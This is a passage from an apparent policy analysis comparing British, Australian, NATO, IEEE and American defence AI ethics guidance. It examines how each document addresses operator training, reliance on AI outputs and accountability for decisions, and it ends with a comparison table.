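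Evidence from projects is limited, but Kainos, a software company that worked with Dstl, reports that workshops on ethics and harm helped decide where and when to bring a human into the loop. The workshops drew on the ministry's ethical principles, which JSP 936 also implements, so they show that such guidance can affect the operator's role in a design. However, Kainos was describing its own work, and deciding where to put a person is only a first step towards finding out what that person can do.

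Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the practical difficulties of the directive in a 2026 report, whose abstract appears on the aggregator Pulse Augur. They based it on a structured review of the requirements, so it is better evidence about the directive's text than about operators.

Some of the detail a project team would want is in Part 2, the guidance volume. According to a resource page on *JSP 936* from the same set of discussion cards, Part 2 is an ethical risk assessment toolkit and was not publicly available in July 2025. Britain's Defence AI Centre has also published a handbook for practitioners. The law firm Burges Salmon says the handbook is organized around a system's life cycle and indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to design, document and assure AI.

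### Australia's checklist

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) reports on a 2019 workshop in Canberra that drew 104 people from 45 organizations. The report is not an official position of Australia's defense department, so nobody has to comply with it. It sorts twenty topics under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Several of these topics concern operators, including education, human factors, confidence and misuse.

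It also offers a checklist, a matrix for describing ethical risks and their treatment, and an assurance plan for larger programs. The checklist's strongest provision about the operator, as quoted in iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI*, requires teams to describe how the "AI integrates with human operators". Teams must also describe the military context and the types of decision the system will support.

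This wording is only a question, and a team could answer it with "the officer reads the summary." But the three instructions work well together. After describing a headquarters with a briefing every morning and a decision about moving an aircraft, a team will find it harder to overlook the officer's deadline when it explains how the officer uses the summary.

The assurance plan is for programs above a certain threshold of ethical risk. The Defence Science and Technology Group, the department's research organization, describes it as a contractor's plan for assuring that software meets legal and ethical requirements. It could become binding through a contract, as DIU's worksheets did. But it covers the software, so a contractor might write a thorough plan without saying what training the officers will get.

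The workshop's method may be more useful to operators than the checklist. Participants proposed hypotheses on an online platform, added evidence for or against them and rated each other's ideas. Devitt and colleagues say that in earlier uses of the platform, people low in an organization's hierarchy contributed more ideas than those higher up, and their ideas gained more support. A junior officer might write there that nobody opens the source reports, but would be less likely to say so in a meeting with the commander. The claim about earlier uses needs independent support, because Devitt disclosed that she owned the platform.

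A later report from the Defence Science and Technology Group addresses reliance more directly. It encourages developers to consider whether the fastest or most accurate algorithm best helps a decision-maker, since a less efficient one may better fit how people ought to reason. For example, a summarizer could help a staff officer more if it took a minute longer but grouped claims by how certain their sources were. The report also calls for research on what information people need to judge well. It gives developers advice and seven hypothetical scenarios to work through, but doesn't set a test for operators.

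*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), a short article with the same title as the workshop report, is the only public account of the method in use. It describes the building of a system called Athena AI. Two of the article's authors had helped write the original method, and Bornstein worked for the company that built the system. The article shows that a company was willing to work with the method, but outsiders would need to test operators to know whether the method helped them.

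### NATO's unfinished standard

NATO and its member countries have committed to six principles for AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. In January, a text on digital transformation still referred to principles of responsible use (NATO, 2026). "Responsibility and accountability" is probably the most relevant to the operator because it concerns who answers for a decision. None of the six headings mentions training or reliance.

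NATO (2023) announced that its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board had begun work that February on a "user-friendly" certification standard, which was meant to make the principles practical. By users, NATO meant industries and institutions that want to show that their projects comply, not the people who operate the systems. The British directive described the standard as still in development in November 2024, and NATO doesn't appear to have issued it since.

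The review board also expects project owners to assess their own projects periodically. NATO has not yet issued the standard. It says its own bodies will have to comply once it does, while member countries may choose whether to use the toolkits.

NATO has a version of the American toolkit. Matthew Johnson, DoD's responsible AI chief, said in autumn 2024 that his team had developed it with NATO and matched it to NATO's principles, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*. He said it was not publicly available. No public evidence shows how projects have used it, and outsiders can't tell whether its questions about operators match the American ones.

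Johnson hoped that aligned processes would let one country accept a model that another had already certified. This could save months of repeated testing, but the certificate would cover only what the first country had tested. If British officers worked well with the summarizer because they had two hours and a second reader, that would be weak evidence of how well American officers would work with it in ten minutes. Countries that share certificates would also need to share the conditions under which operators passed the tests. Britain already has a partial safeguard, since its senior officers must satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy before their forces use it.

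### A framework from engineers

The engineers' association IEEE publishes technical standards, but its text on military decisions, *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle of Autonomous and Intelligent*, is a white paper. It appeared on October 4, 2024 and is still listed as active. According to IEEE's page, the working group behind it has no active standards or projects, so nobody has to comply with the framework and that group is not preparing a binding version.

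The abstract presents the framework as a way to determine "human responsibility and accountability across the entire lifecycle". This could help the staff officer, because other people's decisions about the design, the tests and the deadline can make a briefing false long before the officer approves it. On the four-level scale, the abstract only names the matter of the decision, and doesn't mention training or reliance. No project seems to have reported publicly on using the framework.

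The Special Competitive Studies Project (2025), an American policy organization, gives training more prominence than CDAO does. It calls for a framework in which "Education, training, and human-machine integration" is a separate stage from buying and testing the system. CDAO includes training among the tasks of deployment, where it is easier to overlook. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2026) addresses its toolkit to users as well as policymakers and developers. Both are recommendations from outside the armed forces.

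### Binding rules or detailed wording

The table gives the strongest public provision in each document. The IEEE row is based on the abstract, and the NATO row on the six principles.

| Document | Competence | Reliance | Human decision | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIU worksheets | Question about who the end users are | Question about verifying single outputs | Questions about who can change or roll back the system | Vendors whose contracts require it |
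| DoD toolkit | Evidence that training succeeded | Questions about confidence and double-checking | Question about human involvement | Nobody, unless a program or contract requires it |
| JSP 936 | Standard that each project sets | Standard without a figure | Required statement of involvement and responsibility | All ministry staff, with tailoring |
| Australian method | Names education as a topic | Question about how AI integrates with operators | Question about the decisions it supports | Nobody, unless a contract requires the assurance plan |
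| NATO principles | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Names responsibility | NATO and its members, by political commitment |
| IEEE white paper | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Names responsibility | Nobody |

JSP 936 is ahead in all three columns, but an officer could still be better off under the American toolkit, because its detailed wording is more useful to a willing team. A British headquarters might meet its duty to train with a short briefing, whereas an American team that takes CDAO's training items seriously would cover the system's errors and check whether the course had worked.

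Whether guidance is binding matters more when a team is in a hurry, because an American team can skip the training items, while a British team must provide some training. The British team's organization must also send one of the ministry's most senior civil servants a yearly statement of ethical assurance with auditable evidence. Hurried teams are common enough to worry about, as DIU found when vendors first filled in its worksheets.

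There isn't yet enough public evidence to show that the British approach produces better operators. The appointment of senior officers doesn't prove it either, because American components also designated people to lead on responsible AI under much less binding guidance.

A compulsory rule probably helps the operator most when an outsider can check whether the team has followed it. A team's claim to have provided "appropriate training" is hard to dispute, but a reviewer can easily see that a project has no acceptance criterion for its users or that nobody at the receiving organization has accepted the risk. DoD could copy the acceptance criterion without a new department-wide policy, because a program manager could put it in the contract.
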